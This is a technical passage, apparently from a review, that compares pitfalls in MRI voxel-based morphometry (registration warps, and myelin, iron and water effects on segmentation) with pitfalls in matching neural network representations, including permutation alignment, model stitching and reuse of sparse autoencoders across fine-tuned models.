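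DARTEL's velocity field also stays fixed throughout the flow, which Ashburner notes prevents it from producing some shapes. *Diffeomorphic registration using geodesic shooting and Gauss–Newton optimisation* (Ashburner and Friston, 2011) presents a later algorithm, from a family of methods in which the velocity can change during the flow. According to Pereira and colleagues, that paper makes clear that DARTEL underperforms when a brain needs large deformations. Fonov and Collins question diffeomorphic registration more broadly, arguing that the constraints needed to guarantee a diffeomorphism do not necessarily make the match between people more accurate.

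Pereira and colleagues tried loosening the constraints by adding a second warp to grey matter maps that SPM8 had already registered. This warp treats the brain like a thick fluid, with very little penalty for local distortion. In Alzheimer's disease and semantic dementia, the resulting maps were sharper and followed the known pattern of shrinkage more closely, but in frontotemporal dementia the extra step brought no benefit. Fewer significant voxels appeared in unexpected places, which may mean that the method produced fewer false findings or, as the researchers admit, that it missed real but unexpected ones. However, the landmarks scattered about as much as they had with standard SPM and DARTEL, and errors were still largest where local shrinkage was most severe.

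## Networks matched too loosely and too flexibly

The map that matches two networks, like a warp between two brains, can have too little freedom, which creates false differences, or too much, which hides real ones. Researchers have documented both errors, often in cases they built so that they knew the right answer, which brain researchers can rarely do.

### A rotation of ten degrees

Suppose that a base model represents some concept, say French text, by a direction $v$ of length 1. After fine-tuning, the same concept lies along $v'$, at an angle $\theta$ to the old direction. Every later layer that used to read $v$ now reads $v'$, so the model behaves exactly as before. Subtracting one direction from the other leaves a vector of length

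$$\lVert v'-v\rVert = 2\sin(\theta/2).$$

At 10 degrees, the difference vector is 17 percent as long as the feature, although nothing about the model's handling of French has changed. Its length is proportional to the strength of the feature, so it is large on French text and zero elsewhere, and it points almost at a right angle to $v$. A researcher searching the difference for new directions could therefore easily conclude that fine-tuning had added something about French.

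This rotation would barely lower a similarity score. The cosine of the angle, a common measure of how well two directions agree, is still 0.985. For small angles, the cosine falls with the square of the angle, while the difference vector grows in proportion to the angle. Two representations can therefore score as nearly identical and still leave a clear residue when one is subtracted from the other. The false difference caused by the half-millimetre border shift in VBM is likewise proportional to the shift.

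The residue is much larger between separately trained networks. The rotations that McCann fitted between copies of Pythia-70m imply a typical difference vector about 1.4 times as long as the feature, so subtracting those networks without matching them would be pointless. Small angles are a greater concern for base and fine-tuned models, because researchers subtract those directly.

### Networks that differ only in the order of their units

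Separately trained networks once looked more different than they were, because researchers compared their weights without reordering their units. The test was to average the weights of two networks and measure the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The average usually had a much higher loss than either network, as if the two lay in separate valleys with a ridge between them. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, measure the height of this ridge, the loss barrier, as

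$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A+\lambda\Theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\Theta_A)+L(\Theta_B)\big),$$

where $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ are the weights of the two networks and $L$ is the loss.

A barrier can arise between two networks only because their units are in a different order. In a small example, network A has two units and computes $\sigma(x_1)-\sigma(x_2)$, and network B is the same network with its units swapped. Averaging their weights gives both units the input $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and an outgoing weight of zero, the average of $+1$ and $-1$. The averaged network therefore outputs zero for every input.

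Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways of finding a good order for a network's units. The first pairs units whose activations agree over the training data. The second pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights, which needs no data and takes seconds to minutes. Finding the best pairing by weights is computationally infeasible for deep networks, so the program reorders one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until no reordering improves the match. The third and slowest method trains the order directly to reduce the loss of the averaged network.

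On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all of these methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reordering removed the barrier between two residual networks, a common design for image recognition, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, reordering lowered the barrier by 67 percent. Networks of ordinary width and networks early in training kept a barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a case in which no reordering removes the barrier, though ordinary training does not seem to produce such cases. *Mode Combinability* (2023) adds that the original demonstrations used networks with layer normalisation, one way of rescaling activations, and that Jordan and colleagues later extended them to networks with batch normalisation or no normalisation.

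A barrier that remains after reordering is hard to interpret. The search may have missed the right order, since ResNet50, a standard residual network, has about $10^{55109}$ possible orders. The networks may also be related by something other than reordering, as Ainsworth and colleagues suspected, or they may really differ.

The disappearance of a barrier between two networks is weaker evidence that they are the same than it seems. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on different mixtures of 100 classes. One mixture took 20 percent of its examples from the first fifty classes and 80 percent from the rest, and the other did the reverse. When they reordered one network's units to match the other's and averaged the weights, the resulting network had a lower loss on the full set of classes than either original. The two networks' weights were compatible even though each had presumably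 learned different classes best.

### Rotating the residual stream

Reordering units is not enough to match transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* tested small six-layer models, trained from different random starts on images or book text. All the matching methods reorder the units inside the feed-forward layers (which apply $\sigma$ to each unit), but they differ in how they treat the residual stream and how they find the match. These are the loss barriers that remained after matching.

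| Method | CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 images | Book text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching by activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching by weights, rotating the residual stream | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained matching, only reordering the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained matching, rotating the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two methods differ only in whether they may rotate the residual stream, so the gap between them is good evidence that rotation matters. But the rotation also has to be accurate. Matching by weights already includes a rotation, and on text it did no better than trained reordering. The paper found that this rotation differed from the trained one by angles mostly below 45 degrees, while the order of the units and attention heads hardly changed during training. This correction, which the paper calls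 minor, lowered the barrier on text from 1.57 to 0.41. As in the ten-degree example, a match that is nearly right can leave much of the false difference in place. These are small models, though, and even the best method left a barrier between the two language models.

Comparing the units of feed-forward layers, often called neurons, may not require rotation, since a general rotation of these units would change what the network computes. If each neuron also mainly represents one concept, neurons are natural units of comparison, and reordering them may be enough more often than rotation-based methods assume. Matching neurons one to one reveals less about what two networks share when each neuron mixes unrelated concepts.

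The residual stream, by contrast, has no $\sigma$ of its own to single out particular coordinates. In the experiments above, reordering its coordinates left a barrier that rotation removed or reduced. This matters for many sparse autoencoders, which take the residual stream as input. Even a neuron with a clear meaning in one network may have no counterpart in another. For example, one network could have a single neuron for dogs where another has a neuron for each of several breeds, and no reordering would match those one to one. For now, the sensible course is to reorder neurons and rotate the residual stream. Rotating neurons would give the match more freedom than the network's design justifies.

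### A base model's dictionary on its fine-tuned version

Researchers often compare a base model with its fine-tuned version without fitting any transformation between their representations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million latents on the base model of OpenAI's GPT-4o, then applied it unchanged to conversations with fine-tuned versions. Tests on Google's Gemma 2 models suggest that this kind of reuse mostly works.

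*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) replaced activations in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with reconstructions from the base model's dictionary. On 409,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, this added 0.863 to the base model's prediction loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. The gap is small, but the reconstructions already raised the base model's loss considerably, and chat training should have its largest effects on other kinds of text.

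*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) came closer to ordinary use of a chat model. It took the base model's dictionaries at five layers and trained them further on chat conversations. On text that the chat model had generated, the retrained dictionaries gave a slightly lower loss than the originals, a difference that the paper considers unimportant. One of its measures is the share of loss recovered,

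$$\frac{l_z-l_t}{l_z-l_c},$$

where $l_c$ is the model's normal loss, $l_t$ the loss with reconstructed activations and $l_z$ the loss with the activations set to zero. This is a lenient scale, since wiping out a layer does enormous damage. If the normal loss were 2.9 and wiping out the layer raised it to 12, a reconstruction that raised it to 3.2 would still score 0.97.

*Gemma Scope* (2024) compared dictionaries from the base version of Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries from the chat version, using 1,024 replies generated by the chat model. The base dictionaries were almost as good by prediction loss but worse by a stricter measure, the fraction of variance they failed to explain. *Gemma Scope* suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight of existing concepts and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next word.

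A slight rotation would produce the same pattern. If a feature turns by 10 degrees, its old direction still captures 98.5 percent of its strength but misses 3 percent of its variance, which may hardly affect prediction. If rotation is the cause, fitting one rotation between the base and chat activations should remove most of the extra error, while error caused by new concepts would remain. Until someone runs that check on a given pair of models, a good loss score supports reusing the dictionary as a whole but is not good evidence about a small change in any single latent.

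### Stitching together networks that use different information

A trained linear map avoids false differences of this kind, but it can produce false similarities. Researchers who stitch networks usually train the map on the task and call the two networks similar if the stitched network is about as accurate as the one that supplied the late layers. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this criterion on networks they knew to be different.

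They coloured the backgrounds of MNIST digits so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. A network can classify such images by shape or by colour. They trained one network to use shape by showing it digits on random backgrounds, and another to use colour by labelling each image by its background, regardless of the digit. Then they joined the early layers of the colour network to the late layers of the shape network and trained the map between them on images where colour and digit agree. At all five layers where they joined the networks, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone, which made the two networks fully compatible by the usual criterion.

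The colour network never needed shape, but its early layers may still have passed some shape information along. Smith and colleagues therefore fed plain coloured images, with no digit, into a network trained on colour alone and stitched it to a network trained on grey digits. The stitched network classified the colours with 100 percent accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99 percent on digits. Stitching also worked when they replaced the first network's activations with 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one per class.

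Larger networks behaved similarly. Stitching random clusters into a network trained on ImageNet gave accuracy below 5 percent at the two earliest joins, 97 percent at the third and 100 percent after that. The same network reaches 76 percent on real photographs. In another test, photographs from ten classes went through the early layers of an ImageNet network and then the late layers of a network trained to recognise birdsong. Accuracy rose from 15 percent at the earliest join to 88 percent at the last, above the birdsong network's 78 percent on its own task.

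Simple algebra explains much of this. Let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{10}$ be the average activations for ten classes in the first network. Unless these points happen to line up in a special way, for any ten targets $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$ in the second network there is a linear map with a constant offset, $T$, such that

$$T(\mu_k)=t_k \quad\text{for every } k.$$

The map can send each cluster to a region that the second network assigns to the right class. It doesn't matter how the inputs came to be clustered, or whether class 7 in one network is class 7 in the other. Smith and colleagues confirmed the second point by stitching a network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitching succeeded, especially in later layers. Accuracy fell when they made the random clusters overlap more.

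At the last join, stitching reveals almost nothing about the second network, because only one linear layer is left, and the map and that layer together form a single linear classifier on the first network's activations. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) treats this case separately. For earlier joins, it uses kernel alignment, a relative of CKA, to bound the extra error from stitching, provided that the later layers cannot magnify small changes without limit. The theorem shows that similarity leads to successful stitching, but the random clusters are a counterexample to the converse.

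The experiment with coloured digits follows standard practice but allows information to leak. The experiments with plain colours and noise rule out leaks, but they train the map on a task that the second network never learned, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge departs from the usual procedure. Together, the experiments make a strong case, because the result was the same with either weakness removed.

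Stitching does sometimes fail, though. Smith and colleagues used a network trained on stylised photographs, whose textures give no clue to the class, so it had to rely on shape. When they stitched its early layers into an ordinary ImageNet network, accuracy reached at most 49 percent, far below 76 percent. In the other direction, stitching succeeded from the third join onwards. They attribute the failure mainly to the stylised network's weaker performance, so even here the score may reflect how well each network separates its classes more than what information the two share.

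### Layers that match other layers better than themselves

*Model Stitching*, a 2022 paper by Hernandez and colleagues, had already reported unexpectedly high accuracy when joining small residual networks. According to Smith and colleagues, this happened even when a late layer of one network fed a much earlier layer of another. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, based a test on this odd result. Any sensible measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself and, between two networks of the same design, favour the layer at the same depth.

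They trained ten residual networks and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and compared all pairs of layers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each measure picked the expected layer. Direct matching fits the map to reproduce the second network's activations, without regard to the task. One can score it by how closely the activations agree or by the stitched network's accuracy.

| Measure | Same network, residual | Same network, transformer | Two networks, residual | Two networks, transformer |
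|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on the task | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 | 100 | 19 | 18 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |
| Picking at random | 12.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 8 |

In a transformer, stitching trained on the task rated some other layer a better match than the layer itself about three times in four. Each map had started from the direct-matching solution, which passes this test, so the task training must have caused the failure. This may be partly a ceiling effect, since tiny differences decide which layer ranks first if nearly every join reaches excellent accuracy. But a measure that gives distant layers nearly perfect scores is still not much use for telling them apart.

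Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the trained map produces activations that do not occur in the second network in normal use but that the network happens to classify correctly. To check, they trained a detector for each layer to separate the layer's usual activations from unusual ones, then applied it to the stitched activations. In most cases the detector separated stitched from genuine activations almost perfectly. Even some maps from a layer to itself, which changed nothing at first, produced unusual activations after training. With direct matching, high accuracy went together with normal-looking activations.

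### Repairs and what they cost

Direct matching needs no labels and little computation, since a single least-squares calculation gives the map. Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the similarity score fell along with the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the representation, both when they degraded representations by keeping fewer and fewer directions and when they compared layers at different depths. Across three image collections and two network designs, the rank correlation for direct matching scored by accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.98.

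Yet between separately trained transformers, direct matching scored by accuracy found the corresponding layer only 12 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Every measure did badly on this test, so corresponding depth may be a poor standard for transformers, whose neighbouring layers can be very similar. Checking a measure this thoroughly also takes a lot of computation. Balogh and Jelasity computed about 40,000 maps, all for image classifiers, which took more than one and a half years of processing time on a graphics card.

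They still recommend task-trained stitching for showing that two networks are not similar, since a failure under such generous conditions should be evidence that the networks differ. Smith and colleagues disagree, because a failed stitch may only mean that training did not find a good map. Both are partly right. Smith and colleagues started their maps from random values and tuned nothing, so their failures are weak evidence. A failure would be considerably stronger evidence if the map had started from the direct-matching solution and been trained thoroughly.

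Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, argue that direct matching is too strict in another way, because it counts errors in directions that later layers ignore. Their alternative, functional latent alignment, compares the stitched network with the second network at every layer from the join to the last layer but one. If $a_l$ is the second network's own activation at layer $l$ and $\hat a_l$ is the activation after stitching, the map minimises

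$$\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} C_l\,\frac{\lVert \hat a_l-a_l\rVert}{\lVert a_l\rVert},$$

where $j$ is the layer at the join, $k$ is the last layer and the weights $C_l$ add up to 1. Training this map means running the later layers at every step, so it costs more than one least-squares calculation.

Neither repair solves the problem that Smith and colleagues found. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with an added coloured pixel that revealed the class. The network did little better than chance on ordinary photographs, but it stitched well into the deep layers of a normal network under every method they tried, including direct matching and functional latent alignment. In a further test, they added the pixel only when training the map, so neither network had been trained on it. Every method still produced a map that exploited it.

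Their remedy is to train the map on different images. They start from random noise and adjust it until the first network gives it nearly the same activations as a real photograph. The second network responds to the noise and the photograph in the same way only if it ignores the same things as the first. A network that uses only one pixel will classify noise with the right pixel as a cat, but a normal network will not, so the map no longer has a sensible target. With these images, the similarity between the pixel network and the normal one quickly fell to chance, and the map mostly stopped exploiting unseen pixels.

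This remedy also has drawbacks. It needs a new set of synthetic images for each first network and each join. Measured similarity fell somewhat even between networks that differed only in their random starting values. If two networks agreed on all real photographs but disagreed on strange synthetic ones, the method would report a difference that doesn't matter in ordinary use. Athanasiadis and colleagues say there is no true measure of functional similarity that could settle such cases. They also found that, in transformers, the variant of their method that matches only the final output generally gave the highest similarity but made more use of unseen cues.

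*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) restricts the map between networks. Ordinary stitching works in one direction and can draw on activity that has no effect on the first network's own behaviour. Grant's method learns a rotation for each network that separates the directions that affect behaviour from the rest. It then swaps only the relevant part between networks, in both directions, and checks whether each network behaves correctly with the other's information. Comparing $n$ networks takes $n$ rotations instead of a separate map for every pair. But the researcher must know how a network should behave after a swap, which is easy in the counting tasks Grant mostly uses and much harder for open-ended text.

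### Better fit and worse identification

Flexible maps also make it hard to tell which of several networks is the right match. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured this in a simulation where the right match was known. They fitted a linear map to each of 20 vision networks so that its representation predicted 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out as well as possible. They then used one adjusted network to generate artificial choices, with as much random variation as people show, and fitted all 20 original networks to those choices from scratch. The network that generated the choices should predict them best.

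The network that had produced the artificial choices came first less than 20 percent of the time with a few thousand choices, and still less than 80 percent of the time with 4.2 million. Guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time. The errors were systematic, because one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly came first on data that others had produced. Giving every network a map of the same size did not help. Restricting the maps made the right network easier to identify, but it also made all the networks worse at predicting real human choices. With unrestricted maps, several networks predicted people's choices almost as well as the noise in the data allowed, and none was significantly better than all the rest.

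The simulation partly builds in this difficulty, since fitting every network to the same human data makes the networks more alike before they are compared. Real studies also do this, however, and the true model is usually not among their candidates. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing pictures on which the candidates disagree, which would make them easier to tell apart while keeping the flexible map.

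### Stiff warps and free maps

Age differences looked stronger to Callaert and colleagues with the older, stiffer warp. This apparent increase may be the same kind of error as the barriers between networks whose units have not been reordered to match. A map that is too restricted leaves differences in position, which the analysis then counts as differences in substance. The parallel is close, but the evidence from networks is firmer because the reorderings and rotations used on them leave their outputs unchanged. Any difference these remove was therefore only a difference in coordinates, and there is no such guarantee for brain warps.

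The parallel between the two fields is weaker when maps have too much freedom. A sufficiently free map can hide real differences in either field, but freedom alone does not explain the failures of stitching. Balogh and Jelasity used the same family of linear maps throughout, and only the maps trained on the task failed to match a layer to itself. VBM software fits a warp to make images agree, without using information about who is a patient. The equivalent of task-trained stitching would be adjusting the warp until the patients' scans passed as healthy. Direct matching is much more like registration and has a similar weakness. It can bring two networks into close agreement while they rely on different cues, just as a warp can make two brains look alike while aligning the wrong folds.

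## Myelin and iron that look like a change in grey matter

Even a warp that aligns every fold correctly cannot fix mislabelled tissue, because it only moves the labels that segmentation has assigned. The segmentation program assigns them mainly by brightness, which varies with a tissue's composition as well as its type. Most VBM studies use T1-weighted scans, in which white matter is bright, grey matter is darker and fluid is darkest. White matter is bright largely because of myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres. When grey matter gains myelin or iron, it brightens too, and the program may count some of it as white matter even though the amount of tissue has not changed.

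### A voxel that is 60 percent grey matter

No tissue has a single brightness. As well as uneven fields and mixed border voxels, *Brain MRI Segmentation with Multiphase Minimal Partitioning* lists scanner noise and the internal structure of the tissue itself as causes. The tissues' ranges of brightness therefore overlap, and programs such as SPM work with probabilities:

$$P(\text{grey}\mid y) = \frac{p(y\mid\text{grey})\,\pi_{\text{grey}}(x)}{\sum_k p(y\mid k)\,\pi_k(x)} .$$

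Here $y$ is the voxel's brightness, and $\pi_k(x)$ is the prior map's probability that tissue $k$ lies at position $x$. If a brightness is equally likely in grey and white matter, the choice between them depends on the prior map.

Voxels on the border between tissues can be measured wrongly even without noise. Suppose that pure grey matter has a brightness of 60 and pure white matter 100. A voxel that is 60 percent grey and 40 percent white then has a brightness of 76. A program that assigns each voxel to a single tissue labels this one grey, so it counts 1 instead of 0.6. If the grey share falls to 45 percent, the brightness rises to 82, the label changes to white, and a loss of a quarter looks like a total loss. A fall from 95 to 55 percent leaves the label unchanged. This mixing of tissues within a voxel is called the partial volume effect. It can also make other tissues look like grey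 matter. If fluid has a brightness of 20, a voxel that is half fluid and half white matter has a brightness of 60, the same as pure grey matter.

Estimating fractions solves the first problem, since $(100-76)/(100-60)$ gives back 0.6. But the calculation relies on knowing how bright the pure tissues are. If extra myelin raises the local grey matter from 60 to 64, the mixed voxel's brightness becomes 78.4 and its estimated grey fraction drops to 0.54. A pure grey voxel beside it drops from 1 to 0.9, so both appear to have lost a tenth of their grey matter.

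Something similar probably happens in childhood, when the cortex appears to thin. In *Apparent thinning of human visual cortex during childhood is associated with myelination*, Natu, Gomez and colleagues link this thinning to myelin, which brightens the deepest layers of the cortex and so moves the visible border with the white matter into the grey matter. *Multisystemic Increment of Cortical Thickness in Congenital Blind Children* suggests that the opposite effect may partly explain why blind children have an unusually thick cortex, because loss of sight delays myelination of the visual system.

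### Four images of the same brain

Lorio, Kherif and colleagues (2016), in *Neurobiological origin of spurious brain morphological changes*, separated the tissue properties that contribute to a T1-weighted image. They scanned 120 healthy adults, aged 18 to over 80, with quantitative MRI, which measures physical properties of tissue at each voxel instead of brightness on an arbitrary scale. The 18-minute session produced three maps. $R_1$, the rate at which the tissue's magnetisation recovers after a radio pulse, mostly reflects myelin. $R_2^*$, the rate at which the signal fades, reflects iron. Proton density (PD) reflects water.

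A standard equation predicts the brightness of a T1-weighted image from these maps:

$$S = \sin\alpha \cdot f(R_1)\cdot \text{PD}\cdot e^{-T_E R_2^*} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle of the radio pulse and $T_E$ is the short delay before the scanner records the signal. Setting a factor to 1 removes that property from the image. Lorio and colleagues computed four versions of every brain, one from $R_1$ alone and the others with water, $R_2^*$ or both added. They ran VBM on each version and measured cortical thickness with a separate program, FreeSurfer. Since the brain was the same each time, every difference between the versions was false. The table compares the other versions with the one from $R_1$ alone. The putamen, pallidum and substantia nigra are deep structures that help to control movement.

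| Added to the image | Grey matter volume | Cortical thickness | Loss of volume with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Lower across the cortex and in the thalamus, putamen and substantia nigra | Lower in sensorimotor and visual cortex | Stronger in sensorimotor cortex |
| $R_2^*$ | Higher in the pallidum, putamen and substantia nigra | No difference | Weaker in the putamen and pallidum |
| Both | Lower, in a pattern like that for water | Lower in sensorimotor and visual cortex | Stronger in sensorimotor cortex, weaker in the putamen and pallidum |

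Water has this effect because grey matter holds more of it than white matter, which makes the two more alike in brightness. *Mitigating the Impact of MR Sequence Parameters* (Blattner, Romascano and colleagues, 2026) uses densities of 85 for grey matter and 70 for white. Multiplying the earlier brightnesses of 60 and 100 by 0.85 and 0.70 gives 51 and 70, so grey matter goes from 60 to 73 percent as bright as white matter. The contrast and the measured volume and thickness all fell most in sensorimotor and visual cortex, which are rich in myelin.

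Lorio and colleagues report the size of these differences as statistical effects, not as percentages. On a related problem, Blattner and colleagues report that differences in contrast can shift estimates of cortical thickness by up to 5 percent, or 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. For comparison, people with relapsing–remitting multiple sclerosis lose roughly 0.5 to 1.35 percent of their brain volume per year. Blattner and colleagues mostly found that higher contrast went with a thinner cortex, whereas Lorio and colleagues found the reverse in sensorimotor and visual cortex. A single correction for contrast would therefore not suit the whole brain.

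Removing all the water from an image changes it much more than any difference between patients and healthy people would, so the main comparison exaggerates the effect to expect in a clinical study. The results on ageing are more relevant because they come from natural variation between people. They show that the apparent loss of grey matter with age depends partly on which tissue properties affect the image. No version of the image reveals the true volume, so we can't tell from these results which estimate is right.

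### Iron in the deep structures

Iron affects a T1-weighted image in two opposite ways. It makes the signal fade faster, which darkens grey matter and makes it easier to tell from white matter, as in the $R_2^*$ row of the table. But it also raises $R_1$, which brightens grey matter. The brightening is usually the larger effect, because the scanner records the signal before it has had much time to fade.

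In *Disentangling in vivo the effects of iron content and atrophy* (2014), Lorio, Lutti and colleagues segmented the brains of 96 healthy adults twice, once with $R_1$ maps and once with maps of magnetization transfer, which depends mainly on myelin and is not affected by iron. The $R_1$ maps gave less grey matter in the pallidum, putamen and substantia nigra, and the gap was larger where $R_2^*$ was higher. Iron accumulates in these structures with age, so they can appear to shrink faster than they do. However, $R_2^*$ also correlated with the water measure (−0.65), so iron may not be the only cause.

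Prior maps make the problem worse. *Automatic segmentation of the striatum and globus pallidus using MIST* explains that the pallidum is barely visible on a T1-weighted scan, so a program has to rely on prior knowledge of where it lies. But SPM's standard maps also came from T1-weighted scans, and they treat the pallidum as white matter.

Lorio, Fresard and colleagues (2016), in *New tissue priors for improved automated classification of subcortical brain structures*, made better tissue priors from the same 96 people. Four raters outlined the deep structures by hand on quantitative maps that show them clearly. If $q$ is the probability, based on these outlines, that a point belongs to a deep structure, the new prior for grey matter is $q + (1-q)\,\pi_{\text{old}}$. Where $q$ is 0.9, an old prior of 0.1 becomes 0.91. These are the average volumes on the left side of the brain, in cubic millimetres.

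| Structure | Standard priors | New priors | Outlined by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum | 402 | 1,032 | 1,319 |
| Thalamus | 3,160 | 4,876 | 5,110 |
| Dentate nucleus of the cerebellum | 122 | 977 | 1,032 |
| Red nucleus | 7 | 50 | 220 |

The automated figures include only voxels that all four raters marked, so part of the remaining gap comes from disagreement between the raters. The pallidum is easy to see on the magnetization transfer maps used in this test, so poor contrast cannot explain why the standard priors missed most of it.

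The researchers then tried both sets of priors on T1-weighted scans of 33 other people. The upper outer part of the putamen showed more volume loss with age under the standard priors than under the new ones, and the difference was larger where $R_2^*$ was higher. Earlier studies had described this area as the one that ageing affects most. The pallidum showed more loss with age under the new priors, presumably because little of it had been classified as grey matter under the standard ones.

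### Changes within half an hour

Broessner, Ellerbrock and colleagues (2021), in *Repetitive T1 Imaging Influences Gray Matter Volume Estimations in Structural Brain Imaging*, tested whether pain changes the brain's structure. In Hamburg, 31 healthy men had a T1-weighted scan, then about 20 minutes of painful electric shocks to the hand during functional MRI, then a second T1-weighted scan. VBM showed grey matter changes, including in areas that process pain.

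A control group of 20 men then had the same sequence of scans without shocks, as did a further 21 in Innsbruck on another scanner. Similar changes appeared in both groups. The study covered 72 people and 96 sessions in total. The table gives the strongest results, from 20 men per group. All are far beyond the usual whole-brain threshold.

| Group | Strongest apparent decrease | Strongest apparent increase |
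|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, shocks | Right caudate, $T$ = 14.26 | Left parietal operculum, $T$ = 13.25 |
| Hamburg, no shocks | Left caudate, $T$ = 10.62 | Left parietal operculum, $T$ = 10.77 |
| Innsbruck, no shocks | Left anterior insula, $T$ = 10.36 | Right angular gyrus, $T$ = 8.79 |

These values measure how consistent the changes were, not their size. The total volume of grey matter did not change significantly in any group. The men in Innsbruck also had a scan after lying still for 15 minutes, before any functional MRI. Fewer regions had changed by then, and the strongest value was 6.17. Twenty of the Hamburg men had another scan four weeks later. It did not differ significantly from their first one, so the effect seems to be temporary. The effect appeared in similar regions with three software packages.

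No one knows the cause. Broessner and colleagues suggest changes in blood flow or movement of fluid between cells and their surroundings. They cite an experiment by Tardif and colleagues in which widening the blood vessels raised measured grey matter volume by 3.32 percent and cortical thickness by 1.85 percent. They consider scanner drift unlikely because the changes were local and occurred on two machines. But both were Siemens scanners with nearly identical settings, so they could share a fault.

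These results also cast doubt on an older finding. Naegel, Hagenacker and colleagues scanned 20 people before and after they watched a flickering checkerboard for 10 minutes (*Short Latency Gray Matter Changes in Voxel-Based Morphometry*, 2017). Grey matter appeared to increase in the primary visual cortex ($T$ = 5.08) and returned to its earlier level within an hour. Naegel and colleagues proposed that fluid shifts had changed the tissue class assigned to some voxels. They had no control group and acknowledged that the order of the scans could explain the increase, but thought this very unlikely because only visual areas changed. But the Hamburg team could have made the same argument about pain areas before it scanned its controls.

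### Why a better warp does not help

In the main analysis by Broessner and colleagues, the software computed one nonlinear warp per person from the average of that person's scans and applied it to each scan. This warp therefore cannot have caused the changes between a person's scans.

More generally, suppose that segmentation gives a voxel the grey matter fraction $g+\varepsilon$ instead of the true $g$. The modulated map then contains the extra term

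$$\varepsilon(\varphi(x))\,\lvert\det D\varphi(x)\rvert .$$

A perfect warp moves this error to the correct anatomical position. If everyone in a group has the error in the same structure, better registration aligns it to the same voxel, which can make the false finding more significant. A crosscoder's latent can likewise have the wrong label even when the two models are perfectly matched.

The error can also enter through the warp, because DARTEL matches segmented maps, not raw scans. If myelin makes a 3-millimetre strip of cortex look 2.85 millimetres thick, the warp stretches the strip to fit the template. After modulation, the measured volume is 5 percent too small, even though the warped map fits the template exactly.

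### Remedies and their limits

Quantitative maps address the cause most directly, because they show whether myelin, iron or water has changed in the same place as the apparent volume. Draganski, Ashburner and colleagues (2011), in *Regional specificity of MRI contrast parameter changes in normal ageing*, used such maps in 26 adults aged 18 to 85. They found, for example, that volume fell and $R_2^*$ rose with age in the putamen. To keep neighbouring white matter out of the grey matter results, they weighted each voxel by its grey matter fraction when smoothing. Suppose that a property is 20 in grey matter and 30 in white, and that three neighbouring voxels are 100, 60 and 0 percent grey. Their values are 20, 24 and 30, and the plain average is 24.7. The weighted average is 21.5, which is much closer to the true 20 but still too high.

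These maps take about 20 minutes to acquire, and most existing studies have only T1-weighted scans. The position of the head also affects $R_2^*$, which is a particular problem for patients with movement disorders. Volumes measured from a quantitative map still depend on the property that gives the map its contrast. Magnetization transfer maps avoid the effect of iron, but a loss of myelin could still look like a loss of grey matter.

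Blattner and colleagues trained a segmentation network that needs only an ordinary scan. They used quantitative maps of 217 healthy adults to simulate T1-weighted images at many scanner settings, and trained the network to give the same labels for every image of the same person. They tested it on three men, each scanned at eight different settings. The correlation between contrast and measured thickness went from −0.64 to 0.10, and the number of cortical regions with a significant correlation fell from 34 to 13 out of 68. But all the simulated images of a person showed the same tissue, so the network learned to ignore scanner settings, not changes in myelin or iron.

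Researchers can also match priors to the population they study. *miniMORPH* uses separate maps for infants of different ages, and *MNI-FTD templates, unbiased average templates of frontotemporal dementia variants* provides maps for forms of that disease. Such maps avoid the mismatch that young-adult priors may have caused in the ageing comparison by Callaert and colleagues. But if patients and controls each have their own priors, a difference between the priors can appear as a difference between the groups. The improved maps of the deep structures come only from healthy people, and Lorio and colleagues warn that abnormal iron deposits in brain disease will have larger effects than normal ageing.

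*MRI Segmentation of the Human Brain* describes several explicit models of partial volume, including some that use the labels of neighbouring voxels. SPM8 and *Fully Automated Whole-Head Segmentation with Improved Smoothness and Continuity, with Theory Reviewed* use a simpler approach, which treats each tissue as a mixture of several classes with different brightnesses, in the same proportions throughout the brain. This helps with border voxels, but a local rise in myelin can still look like a larger share of white matter, as in the example where 0.6 became 0.54.

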